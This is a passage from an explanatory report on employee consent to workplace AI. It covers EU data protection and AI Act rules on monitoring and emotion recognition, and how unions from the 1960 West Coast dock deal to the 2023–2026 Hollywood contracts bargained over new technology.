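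Before starting, the firm has to tell staff what it records and why. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer had read messages an engineer sent from a work account and then dismissed him for using it privately. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania, partly because Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him that it might monitor his messages. Employers and staff seem to disagree about how often such warnings happen. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) cites a survey in which more than half of employers and managers said they had informed staff about digital technologies at work, while fewer than half of workers said their employer had. Only 18 per cent of workers had received a detailed explanation.

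A firm that systematically evaluates people and bases important decisions on the result must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to those people. If high risks remain after its precautions, it must consult the data protection authority before it begins. The GDPR also calls for organisations to seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". Carla's opinion of the log could count as evidence about its risks, but not as permission.

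### Scoring usage in appraisals

The usage score is the hardest part of the notice to defend. An anonymous total is enough to show whether staff use the licences the firm pays for. To find out who serves customers well, the firm can look at solved problems, complaints and the quality of replies.

The firm has a better argument if it describes its purpose as checking compliance. It could say that it may lawfully order staff to use the assistant, so it must be able to check whether they do, and an anonymous total can't show that. This seems right, but the firm needs to know only whether each person has used the assistant in, say, the past month. It doesn't need a running count, a ranking, or a number that affects pay. A simple yes or no might therefore pass the test, but the score in the notice probably would not.

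If an authority let employers define their purpose as "maximum use of AI", almost any way of measuring use would count as necessary. An authority can avoid this by asking why the firm wants employees to use AI, or by deciding the case at the weighing stage, where the firm's wish for employees to adopt AI has to outweigh the score's effect on their pay and promotion. The GDPR doesn't specify which approach an authority should take.

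### Objecting instead of refusing

Employees can object when an employer processes their data on the basis of legitimate interests. According to the Working Party, an employee needed compelling legitimate grounds to object under the old directive. Article 21 of the GDPR moved most of that burden to the organisation. An employee must now give reasons relating to her particular situation, and the employer must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or it needs the data for a legal claim. Employees have no such right when the employer relies on the contract or a legal obligation, which gives employers an incentive to choose those bases and staff a reason to check the choice.

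Suppose one of the 200 has dyslexia and uses the assistant mainly to correct her spelling. Her prompts reveal a disability she has never mentioned at work. She has a strong objection to the named log, and the firm would struggle to show why it must keep her prompts in particular. Carla, who simply dislikes managers reading what she types, has a weaker objection, but she can still complain to the authority that the log was never necessary. Neither woman's objection would excuse her from using the assistant.

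The right to object shares a weakness with consent, because an employee must tell her employer that she minds, which the union organiser in the study by Chowdhary and colleagues called outing yourself. The GDPR has no rule that expressly protects employees from retaliation for objecting, although national employment law may. But the firm must meet the tests of necessity and balance even if none of its 200 employees objects, whereas under a consent rule it could have relied on their silence or clicks alone.

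### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may automate such a decision if the law authorises it, it is necessary for a contract with the person, or the person explicitly consents. Employee consent faces the usual objection that employees cannot freely refuse. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human review and contest the decision.

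Article 22 would apply if the firm's software converted usage scores directly into pay rises, but it may not if Carla's manager reads the score and then writes the appraisal. That depends on what the manager does with the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a manager who always follows the usage score doesn't take the firm outside Article 22 just by signing the appraisal.

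An employee who wins under Article 22 gets a decision made by a human, who may reach the same result. The article does not prevent an employer from scoring people or using AI to advise the person who decides.

### What staff cannot agree to

The rules so far let an employer go ahead if it has good enough reasons and takes enough care. Some practices, however, are unlawful with few exceptions, whatever the employer's reasons and even if staff agree. The main one for ordinary employers is emotion recognition. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) explains that Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans it at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

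The ban covers only systems that work from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as the face or voice. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) lists examples from the Commission's draft guidelines, including systems that infer emotions from how someone types and systems that use voice recognition to track whether call centre staff are angry. So the firm could not use software on its telephone line to score how cheerful Ben sounds, even if Ben asked for it.

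The ban has some odd limits. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, it does not cover inferring emotions from written text, detecting physical states such as fatigue, or a call centre tracking its customers' emotions. The firm could therefore have AI guess Ben's mood from the words of his prompts without breaching this article, though not from the rhythm of his typing. It could also measure how angry his callers sound, and a manager might well use that to judge Ben's performance.

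HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines also allow employers to use these tools for personal training if nobody responsible for personnel sees the data and the results cannot affect appraisal or promotion. Ana could practise difficult calls with a program that gives her feedback on her tone, as long as her manager never learns of the feedback.

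The Italian data protection authority took this idea further on 14 May 2026. A start-up was selling companies a plug-in that estimated employees' stress by analysing the messages they exchanged at work. Companies could ask the start-up for an aggregated report on the stress levels of the staff who used it. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the authority said that employers may not obtain information about employees' emotional wellbeing for any purpose, including preventing illness. The authority had found no violation so far, but warned that the product was likely to break the law and that the start-up must prevent even indirect disclosure of this information to employers.

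The authority relied mainly on the AI Act and Article 113 of Italy's Privacy Code. That article preserves a rule from the Workers' Statute of 1970, which forbids employers to investigate facts irrelevant to a worker's professional abilities. The older rule probably mattered more here, because the plug-in read text and the AI Act's ban covers biometric data. It also explains why a kind purpose did not help the start-up, because the authority objected to the employer knowing, however it found out. Employees could apparently still use such a tool for themselves if nothing reached the employer. An aggregated report does not fully solve the problem, since a manager can learn a good deal about one person from the average for a team of four.

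The Platform Work Directive of 2024 contains a longer list of prohibitions for people who find work through apps. Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or to collect data while workers are neither working nor offering to work. They also may not use these systems to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union, or to infer traits such as health or ethnic origin. The list also protects genuinely self-employed people, but it does not cover the 200, who are ordinary employees.

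### How a ban differs from a consent rule

The July 2026 amendment added a prohibition that depends on consent to the same article of the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the article has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's freely given, specific, informed and explicit consent. The ban on reading employees' emotions has no consent clause, so in the legislators' view, the practice is wrong even if employees agree to it.

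The data protection rules for employees fall between the two. If an authority rejects Carla's consent to the log, the firm may still try to justify the log on other grounds. A ban, like the minimum wage, rules out both consent and any justification the law doesn't list.

A ban on emotion tracking protects employees from being asked to consent to it. Suppose the law instead allowed tracking with consent, and 150 of the 200 employees accepted. Managers would know that the other 50 had refused to let the firm check how they feel about customers. Under the ban, nobody has to refuse, and the authority doesn't have to work out which of the 150 consented freely. A union cannot waive the protection either.

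The law also blocks some uses that workers may want. A call centre worker might want her employer to notice when she is close to tears and give her a break, but the employer can't use an emotion-recognition system for this, even at her request, unless the medical or safety exception applies. This can seem paternalistic. The best answer is that her permission would put pressure on her colleagues, so the choice is not hers alone. That answer is strongest for data that every employer would like and few workers could comfortably withhold, and it would not justify banning the drafting assistant.

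### The law in December 2026

| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on emotion recognition at work | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems in employment | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | The deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |
| Amendments to the GDPR | Proposed by the Commission in November 2025 |
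| Parliament's resolution on algorithmic management | Adopted on 17 December 2025, not binding |
| Quality Jobs Act | No adopted proposal reported |

The AI Act treats systems that monitor or evaluate workers, or that decide on their promotion or dismissal, as high-risk. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using one, and must provide for human oversight. Pape observes that the Act puts fewer obligations on those who use such systems, probably employers, than on those who supply them. These duties do not give workers a say in whether the employer introduces the system.

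Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that legislators have postponed the AI rules for employment and other fields to December 2027. The amending regulation attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer that buys scoring software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to follow these rules.

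These rules might never apply to the 200-person firm. Its assistant drafts replies and does not evaluate anyone, and its usage score may be a simple count, which is hardly AI. Aloisi and De Stefano say that the Act does not cover every tool of algorithmic management. If the firm used AI to grade each employee's replies, that use would clearly be high-risk.

One day before the deadline for the Platform Work Directive, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the laws it requires, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). About half of the other 24 member states were debating legislation. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act swiftly (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). A directive generally does not bind private companies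 until a state has written it into national law, so a courier in a country that is late still has the GDPR but cannot usually hold a private platform to the list in Article 7 of the directive.

The Commission's proposed GDPR amendments were separate from the AI Act changes that became law in July. The text it published in November 2025 would let organisations rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to a balancing test and safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. This would help employers who want to train models on their staff's chats, because it would settle that they may rely on legitimate interests at all. It would also let Farid take his chats out of the training without giving a reason, which is more than Article 21 gives him now. The proposal would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if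 a person could have made it. Parliament and the governments may change all of this in negotiations, so employers should check the current text.

In a resolution passed by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law with stricter rules on algorithmic management for all workers. It wants to ban practices similar to those banned for platforms, as well as all processing of workers' biometric data. It also wants humans to make every decision on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline, and workers who use their rights to be protected from retaliation.

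Parliament states in the resolution's preamble that consent should not be a lawful ground for automated monitoring or decision-making at work. This goes further than the EDPB, which allows exceptions. If this became law, even the version of the log that 140 employees accepted and 60 declined without consequence would need another legal basis. However, Parliament did not repeat the point in its detailed recommendations for the new law, which are the part the Commission would turn into articles.

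According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, the Commission replied that it would respond with a legislative act after consulting employers and unions. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) said that consultation would end on 28 September and promised a proposal later in the year that would aim, among other things, to protect workers from excessive monitoring. On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, hoped for adoption in early December. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to include a duty to suspend harmful systems and to keep employers responsible for software they buy from others.

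Even a proposal adopted this month would change nothing at the firm for some time. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for applying it came five years later, which 24 countries missed. If the Quality Jobs Act took as long, Carla could not rely on it until the end of 2031.

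## How did collective agreements handle earlier workplace technology?

Carla could also turn to a union instead of waiting for a law. An employer can ignore one person who objects to a new machine more easily than a whole workforce that can stop work. Unions have bargained over machines since at least the 1940s. Between 1960 and 1982, dock workers, printers, factory workers and office staff in three countries made agreements that show what workers could refuse and what they got for accepting.

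### What a collective agreement does

A collective agreement is a contract on pay, hours and working conditions between a union and one or more employers. In the United States, a union with majority support bargains for everyone in the group it represents, including people who never joined. The employer may not bypass the union by making deals with individual workers. In *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a company could not refuse to bargain because its workers had already signed individual contracts. So if the firm with 200 customer service workers had agreed with an American union not to log prompts, it could not start logging them just because all 200 workers had clicked to consent.

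If the employer breaks the agreement, the union can file a grievance, and in most American contracts an independent arbitrator then settles the dispute. In return, unions usually promise not to strike while the contract runs.

Most American agreements also contain a management rights clause, which lists decisions that the union leaves to the employer, such as whom to hire, how to organise the work and what equipment to buy. The clause resembles Farid's general promise in 2015 to follow instructions, except that a union negotiated it and can try to narrow it in the next negotiation. A broad clause may let the employer introduce a machine in the middle of a contract without bargaining. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees bargaining, has changed its position more than once on how explicit the clause must be to allow this.

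Even without such a clause, American law may require an employer to bargain only over the effects of a decision, and not over the decision itself. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The company had to bargain over the effects on those workers, such as severance pay, but the Supreme Court held that it did not have to bargain over the decision to end the contract. The Court expressly left open how this applies to automation.

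At the firm, the decision would be whether to buy the assistant, and the effects would include training, targets and any job losses. A union that can bargain only over effects can win concessions on them but has no say in whether the firm buys the assistant. Even where the employer must bargain over the decision, it does not have to agree. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can generally put its last offer into effect, and the workers can strike.

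### The clauses unions have won

*Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020), a working paper from the University of California, Berkeley, collects clauses from American contracts going back to the 1940s. Some follow the legal distinction between a decision and its effects, leaving the choice of technology to management while recognising the union's right to bargain over its impact. Others give workers more say.

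| Type of clause | What workers get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to prepare, and sometimes details of how jobs will change | The hotel workers' union won 165 days' notice of new technology at Marriott |
| Bargaining before introduction | Talks on pay, workload and timing before the machine arrives, sometimes with a trial period | Some contracts in education let staff decide whether to adopt a technology at all |
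| Job guarantees | No layoffs, or a transfer on protected pay | In the 1990s a food processor promised no layoffs, and the union suspended some seniority rights |
| Retraining | Training for new equipment, often in paid time | The delivery company UPS must give union members the new tasks that technology creates in their line of work, and train them |
| Limits on monitoring | Restrictions on what the employer records or how it uses the data | State engineers in Massachusetts may switch off GPS tracking during breaks |

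The wearable sensor terms in Major League Baseball's 2017 contract come close to what European data protection authorities require of consent. They made the sensors "wholly voluntary," ruled out any consequences for players who refused, and barred clubs from using the data to set salaries. A player who agrees to wear a sensor under those terms has a real choice, because his union has already removed the penalty for refusing.

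Clauses that restrict management's right to introduce machines at all were more common in the mid-twentieth century, according to Kresge. Two American unions that could restrict new machines gave up that power in exchange for money and security.

### The longshoremen sell their work rules

In the 1950s, the ILWU, the union of longshoremen on the American West Coast, largely controlled how its members loaded and unloaded ships. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes crews of eight for jobs that seldom needed more than four men at a time, so four worked while the others drank coffee and played cards. The men had struck repeatedly to limit each sling load to 2,100 pounds. Other rules required them to unpack and repack some cargo on the dock even when it arrived ready to load.

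The employers' Pacific Maritime Association wanted smaller crews, bigger loads and freedom to use machines. The union's leaders, under Harry Bridges, believed they could delay these changes but not prevent them. Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo, and the leaders feared the government might impose worse terms. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, reports that after studying the industry, the leaders informally decided in 1957 to let employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen held in their work rules.

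The two sides reached the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on 18 October 1960. The text (ILWU Local 19, *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, 1960) let employers change methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". An employer introducing a new method had to discuss crew sizes with the union. If they could not agree, the employer could use its own number while the dispute went through the grievance procedure, and the men had to keep working unless there was a genuine danger to health or safety. The agreement still banned "speed up", which it defined as an onerous workload for the individual.

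In return, the employers promised 5 million dollars a year for five and a half years. With 1.5 million from an earlier deal, that made 29 million. The money paid for early retirement, other benefits and a guaranteed weekly income if machines reduced the available hours. The guarantee did not cover hours lost to bad trade. If a local union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could cut their payments by up to 13,650 dollars a day.

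Carlsson says that over a third of the votes went against the deal and that younger men were especially critical. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a longshoreman himself, said that "this generation has no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions that an earlier generation had handed down.

The men complained that employers at first made them handle bigger loads without buying machines. In graffiti on the piers, they called these "Bridges loads". By 1963 the union, which had earlier resisted machinery, was demanding more of it. According to Air Freight News, Bridges wanted employers to provide forklifts and mechanise faster, but the employers resisted.

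Trade boomed in the early 1960s, so the men hardly needed the income guarantee. By 1966 the fund had accumulated 13 million dollars, and the union voted to pay 1,200 dollars to each of the 10,000 full-time men. The next contract dropped the guarantee and raised the retirement payment from 7,920 to 13,000 dollars. When that contract expired in 1971, the longshoremen struck for 134 days. They won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week but failed to stop employers from giving the new container cranes to "steady men", who worked regularly for one company. This practice divided the men whose unity had made the 1960 deal possible.

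According to Keesling's figures, hours worked fell by half between 1960 and 1977, from 23.8 million to 12 million, while tonnage nearly tripled. Hourly labour costs rose from 4.13 dollars to 15.53, but the employers' total labour bill rose only from 98 million dollars to 187 million, while American consumer prices roughly doubled. The men who stayed earned far more per hour, but the workforce as a whole cost employers no more in real terms.

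Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about 200 million dollars between 1960 and 1966, roughly seven times what it paid into the fund. This ratio makes the deal look worse than it was, because some of the savings might have come anyway as machines spread.

### The printers trade a veto for lifetime jobs

New York's newspaper printers, who set reporters' copy in metal type, had even more control over their work. Freeman (2021), in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, explains that their foremen also belonged to the union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union. Members with steady jobs could hire their own substitutes whenever they liked. After the Second World War, publishers in other cities provoked bitter strikes by installing new typesetting equipment, but in New York the union kept "a virtual veto over automation".

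The publishers wanted to set type from punched tape and eventually by photography and computer. In December 1962 the printers struck four papers, and the owners of the others locked out their staff. After 114 days, the publishers won the right to use the tape within strict limits. They promised not to lay anyone off because of it and to share the savings with the unions. A few years later, the union could still veto new technology. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that the union demanded half of the wage savings from a computer at the *New York Post*, whose publisher gave up the computer instead.

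By 1974 publishers had less reason to fear a strike. Sherman's *The Long Goodbye* recounts how the printers' leader, Bertram Powers, disguised himself as an apprentice in 1973 to get into a trade show. When he asked whether a new typesetting machine was worthwhile, a salesman told him it could make union printers irrelevant. When printers at the *Daily News* slowed down their work the next year, managers published the paper without them and locked them out for eighteen days.

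The contract that ended the dispute ran for eleven years. It let the *News* and the *Times* automate without limit, ignore seniority when assigning work, drop old work rules and leave jobs unfilled when people left. About 1,800 printers and regular substitutes got a guarantee of work for life and six months' paid leave. The papers also offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reports that members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41.

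In a 1981 interview in History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, Helen Zalph, a *Daily News* printer, said that half as many printers were handling almost double the work. She called the contract "kind of a miracle" but missed the old print shop, where everyone worked in one room and had to know the craft.

Zalph also described a problem with the rights the union had kept. Proofreading and correction still formally belonged to the printers, but reporters now had their own terminals and could correct a story without the printers noticing. In the days of hot metal, the printers would have chased an outsider off the floor for touching the type. A union that bargains over software has the same problem, because it cannot enforce a limit on a program if it cannot see how people use it.

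The printers' national union survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America. Two decades after the deal, the *News* and the *Post* attacked their remaining unions, which could no longer count on a strike to stop publication.

### Norway's right to take part

Norwegian unions had no veto over new technology that they could bargain with. In 1970 the metalworkers' union resolved to oppose computer systems that treated people as a "programmable production factor", and to carry out its own studies where management would not cooperate. Its officials and local branches were unsure how the new machines would affect members' jobs. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist at the Norwegian Computing Center, suggested that they apply for public research money so they could learn as much as the employers knew.

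The employers' association tried to move the project to a research institute it trusted more, but the union refused. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe it as the first major research project in Norway that a union ran without employers.

*The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) describes how the project worked with union branches at four companies from 1971 to 1973. The researchers first wrote papers on planning systems, but Nygaard soon feared that shop stewards, the union's representatives in the workplace, would not use them. The group therefore decided to count only the union's own actions as results. It wrote a textbook for shop stewards and then helped the four branches investigate their own workplaces. At a weapons factory in Kongsberg, for example, the branch evaluated a new control system.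 About 120 people helped produce the reports.

In 1974 the tyre maker Viking-Askim wanted a new computer system to control production. Its union branch asked Nygaard for help and negotiated what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement. The employees won the right to be informed about computer systems and to take part in designing, introducing and using them. Within a year the national confederations of unions and employers signed a framework agreement on the same subject, and the government made a similar one with the public sector unions.

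Norway's 1977 Working Environment Act gave workers in every enterprise the right to be informed about planning and control systems, to be trained in them and to help design them. Nygaard told a seminar in New Zealand in 1980 that technology agreements covered 90 per cent of Norwegian workplaces, according to the newspaper report *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*.

These rights didn't include a right to stop a system. An employer that had informed and involved its staff could still install a system they disliked, without compensating them. Elgsaas and Hegna say that computers came into Norwegian workplaces largely without conflict, and they give the unions much of the credit. Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee, so he is hardly neutral. The lack of conflict could mean that staff had improved the systems, or that they had few ways to resist them.

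Participation nonetheless addressed a problem that money could not, which is that consent can come too late. Carla and her colleagues saw the assistant only after the firm had decided on the log and the score. Under the Norwegian rules, their representatives would have joined the discussion while the firm could still leave the log out. The Norwegian unions had help that is hard to copy elsewhere. Public money paid for their research, and a Labour government with close ties to them turned their agreement into law.

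### Britain's "change must be by agreement"

In 1979 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of British unions, recommended that unions negotiate "new technology agreements". Maree (1984) reprints the advice in *Trade Unions, Redundancies and New Technology Agreements*. Its first objective was that "change must be by agreement". Employers would not introduce new technology until the two sides had settled all the issues, which often meant negotiating before the firm had chosen the equipment. Unions should also seek retraining without loss of pay, a fair share of the benefits, and assurances that managers would not use the technology to monitor staff more closely.

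The TUC failed to win over employers nationally. In June 1979, the government told Parliament that such agreements were best left to employers and unions (Hansard, 1979). In November 1980, the employers' confederation could not agree even a joint statement with the TUC (Hansard, 1981).

Unions therefore bargained company by company. Maree summarises a 1982 survey by the Labour Research Department, a research body close to the unions. The survey drew on 225 agreements and 163 questionnaires from workplaces, mostly offices. Only eight of the agreements covered manual work.

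More than half of the signed agreements let employers install further equipment only with the union's agreement or after the negotiating procedure had run its course. In a typical clause, the company promised not to use new technology, and the union promised not to take industrial action, until they had exhausted the procedure. After that, the company could go ahead and the union could strike. The clause gave workers a useful delay but no veto. British law also presumes that a collective agreement does not legally bind the union and the employer unless they say in writing that it does.

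Of the agreements, 26 per cent ruled out compulsory redundancies, and a further 22 per cent ruled out all redundancies. Even so, jobs had been lost in about a third of the cases surveyed. Few workers got more pay or shorter hours, although half of the respondents thought their work had become more varied, responsible or interesting.

About a quarter of the agreements protected staff against monitoring. One barred employers from using information from the machines to measure work, monitor performance or discipline anyone without the union's prior agreement. That clause would have stopped the usage score at Carla's firm but let the firm keep the assistant, which suggests that a union can protect people from some of a tool's worst effects without having a veto over the tool.

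Critics thought the agreements aimed too low. Bratton and Waddington, whose analysis Maree reports, pointed out that unions bargained at the plant while company boards made the investment decisions elsewhere. An employer could also move its investment to a country with weaker unions. Markey argues in *New Technology, the Economy and the Unions in Britain* that most British unions acquiesced, treating the deals as productivity agreements rather than using them to extend democracy at work. By early 1982 about three million people in Britain were out of work, so unions were poorly placed to threaten strikes over office computers.

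### Consent at a price or orderly surrender?

The longshoremen and the New York printers held something close to a veto and sold it. Defenders of these deals can point to conditions that individual consent at work usually lacks. The longshoremen's leaders studied the technology for years before they signed, and they knew what they were giving up. The members voted on the deal, and the employers paid for it. Freeman calls it a "magnificent accomplishment" that a generation of New York printers and longshoremen lived out their lives in security while their occupations almost disappeared. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019), which represents the West Coast employers, also cited the West Coast deal approvingly in a letter about a Los Angeles terminal, as part of a tradition of modernisation that benefits all sides.

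Carlsson sees the West Coast deal as submission. In his account, the union gave up control of technological change in exchange for payments to the existing workforce, and agreed to become a small labour aristocracy. He also concedes that the union may have had no choice. If so, his reading is closer to Freeman's than it first appears, because workers who cannot save their trade can still negotiate the terms on which it ends. As with the gangrene patient, a lack of good options does not by itself invalidate their consent.

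A better test of consent is what would have happened if the workers had said no. If the longshoremen had voted down the 1960 agreement, the old crews and load limits would have stayed in force until the employers won a strike or the government stepped in. Because the men could have refused and kept those rules for a time, it is reasonable to call their agreement consent, even if the price was low. Whether the majority could consent for the third who voted against is a separate question.

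The printers were in a weaker position in 1974, because the *News* had just shown that it could publish without them. Their vote of 1,009 to 41 is weaker evidence of a free choice than the longshoremen's divided vote, despite the larger margin, for the same reason that 200 clicks are weaker evidence than 140 acceptances and 60 refusals. But the publishers promised 1,800 people work for life, so they must have thought that the union could still hurt them.

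The 200 employees, too, would get better compensation, or a better-designed system, by bargaining before the firm installs an assistant that can handle most enquiries alone. A strike is a serious threat while customers need them to answer the telephone. Once the assistant is installed, the firm can do what the *Daily News* did.

### Workers outside the deal

The West Coast guarantees covered only "present fully registered" longshoremen. Casual and partially registered workers did the same kind of work but had no claim on the fund, and neither did anyone who joined later. Someone who started on the docks in 1965 handled the bigger loads but had never had the old load limits to trade for the guarantees.

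Sherman says that the 1974 guarantee for New York's printers kept their local from bringing younger people into the composing rooms, and that by 2012 only one printer it covered still worked at the *Times*. The outcome was similar at the port of New York, where a different union's deal guaranteed at least 1,600 hours' pay a year from 1964. Some 35,000 men worked there in 1954, and about 8,000 moved 50 percent more cargo in 1989.

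Few unions protected both workers and the positions they held. In the 1980s the car workers' union got Ford and General Motors to keep one position for every two workers who retired, resigned or died. Kresge lists this among the stronger job security programmes, though it allowed half of the vacated positions to disappear.

Hoffer thought that the men had no right to sell what they had inherited. Many New York workers would have disagreed with him about how much their successors were losing. Freeman found that most manual workers hoped their children would escape manual work, and he quotes a veteran garment worker who asked whether the interviewer would want his own children in the trade. Nobody can say that future longshoremen had a right to jobs that did not yet exist, but an employer cannot cite the 1960 vote as the consent of people who joined afterwards, because they neither voted nor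 shared in the payment.

Norway's unions served newcomers better. They had won a right to take part in decisions rather than a payment, and once the 1977 Act included that right, it covered people who started work years later, even if their employers had never signed a union agreement.

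## What do collective agreements on AI allow workers to refuse?

The deals on the docks and in New York's composing rooms secured workers' acceptance of new machines, but none let individual longshoremen or printers decline to use them. Since 2023, unions have bargained over AI in film, journalism, video games and public services, and a few of their agreements do let individual workers refuse to use it. More often, the employer must notify the union and hold talks for some weeks, and may then go ahead.

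### Writers may decline the software

Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that followed, a film or television company "may not require, as a condition of employment," that a writer use a program that generates scripts or similar material, such as ChatGPT. Public Services International, a global federation of public service unions, reprints the clause in its collection *Digital tools, artificial intelligence, and algorithms*. A company may still require writers to use AI that doesn't produce written material, such as a plagiarism checker.

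Writers also need the company's consent before they use generative AI, and the company may refuse, for example because the AI's contribution could weaken the company's copyright. A writer can use the software only if both sides agree, so, unlike the 200 clicks, each side's answer affects the outcome.

Copyright helps explain why the studios could accept the rule. American law has so far protected only work with a human author, and a studio can't earn much from a script that anyone may copy. A customer service firm has no such reason to keep AI out of its writing.

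The rule covers the software but not its output, so a studio may still ask a writer to start from an AI draft, as the firm asks Farid to. But the studio saves little by doing this. According to the Writers Guild's *Know Your Rights*, a page for members that the union updated in November 2026, a company that gives a writer AI-generated material has to disclose it. The company also cannot pay only the fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats the writer as the script's first author. The equivalent at the firm would be to leave Farid's target at eight customers an hour, however many drafts the assistant writes.

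Writers who refuse to use AI can still lose work. They move from project to project, and a producer who prefers writers willing to use AI seldom has to explain why someone else got the job. The rule forbids companies from making AI use a condition of employment, but a writer who suspects a violation would have trouble proving it.

The guild negotiated again in 2026, this time without a strike. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) kept the existing right to refuse and added a paragraph on training. A company that sells an outside firm a licence to train a commercial, publicly available AI system on writers' scripts must now notify the guild in writing and, if the guild asks, meet to discuss the licence and any payment.

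Writers cannot refuse the licence, and the new duty does not apply when a studio trains its own model. The guild still reserves the right to argue that the contract or the law already prohibits such training. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). The deal runs until May 2030, so writers will have the same right to refuse for four years, even if the software becomes more capable.

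The guild also tells members "you should refuse" if a company asks for consent to AI transcription of a pitch meeting, because a transcript amounts to written material that nobody paid for. This is only advice, but it makes refusing easier, because a writer can point to the guild's advice to all members without revealing anything about herself.

### Actors may decline the copy

SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and broadcasters, also struck in 2023. Its new contract with the studios required "informed consent and compensation" when a producer creates or uses a digital replica, meaning an AI copy of a performer's voice or likeness. Actors cannot use this right to refuse work on a set where other people use AI. But it does protect a performer's voice, which is what Farid would most want to keep from the firm's telephone line.

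The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) summarises changes to the 2023 contract. That contract let producers use a replica to dub an actor's performance into another language without asking the actor, so the union had in effect agreed to dubbing on every actor's behalf. For productions that begin filming from July 2027, producers will need each actor's consent.

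Two other changes make it harder for producers to avoid asking for consent or to use it for more than the performer agreed to. The rules now cover replicas made from ordinary footage, so a producer can't avoid the rules by skipping the body scan. Producers may still alter a performance without new consent if they stay within what was "scripted", but that word now refers only to a script the performer had received by the last day of shooting the scene. Before, a producer might have rewritten the scene afterwards and claimed that the actor had agreed to it.

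When producers ask to scan someone, they must also have a business reason they could state, but they need not volunteer it. Performers therefore have to ask, and a background actor on a one-day job may not want to. This kind of consent is weakest at hiring, for the reason the Article 29 Working Party gave about job applicants in 2001.

The 2026 contract also bars producers from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. If a studio could keep filming with copies of striking actors, it would be in the same position as the *Daily News* in 1974, and the actors' individual consent would soon be worth less because their union could no longer defend it.

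Consent rules don't protect actors from "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real people but are not recognisable as anyone, because there is no one whose consent a producer could ask for. Publicity for one synthetic, Tilly Norwood, alarmed many actors. Observers expected the union to demand a payment into a fund for every synthetic, known as the "Tilly Tax", but TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that, according to studio sources, the studios would not consider it.

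The union got a procedure instead. Producers declare that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", and they must notify the union and bargain. The synthetic is compared with a replica as well as a live actor, so a producer who says a stunt is too dangerous must explain why a copy of a consenting, paid performer would not do. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the fee an actor would have earned. The agreement does not define "significant additional value", so the first arbitrator to hear a case will have a lot of freedom to interpret it.

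The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 90 per cent of the votes approved the contract, but only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted. Roughly one eligible member in six therefore approved terms that bind all members.

### Monitoring only with a signature

Carla objects mainly to the log, and clauses from the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) come closest to what she wants. Under one, reprinted in Public Services International's *Data rights and data protection*, the employer may not monitor staff electronically "for any purpose without the written consent of the Employee", who may withdraw it at any time. Under another, consent lapses unless the employee renews it each contract year, and the employer promises "no reprisal" against anyone who declines.

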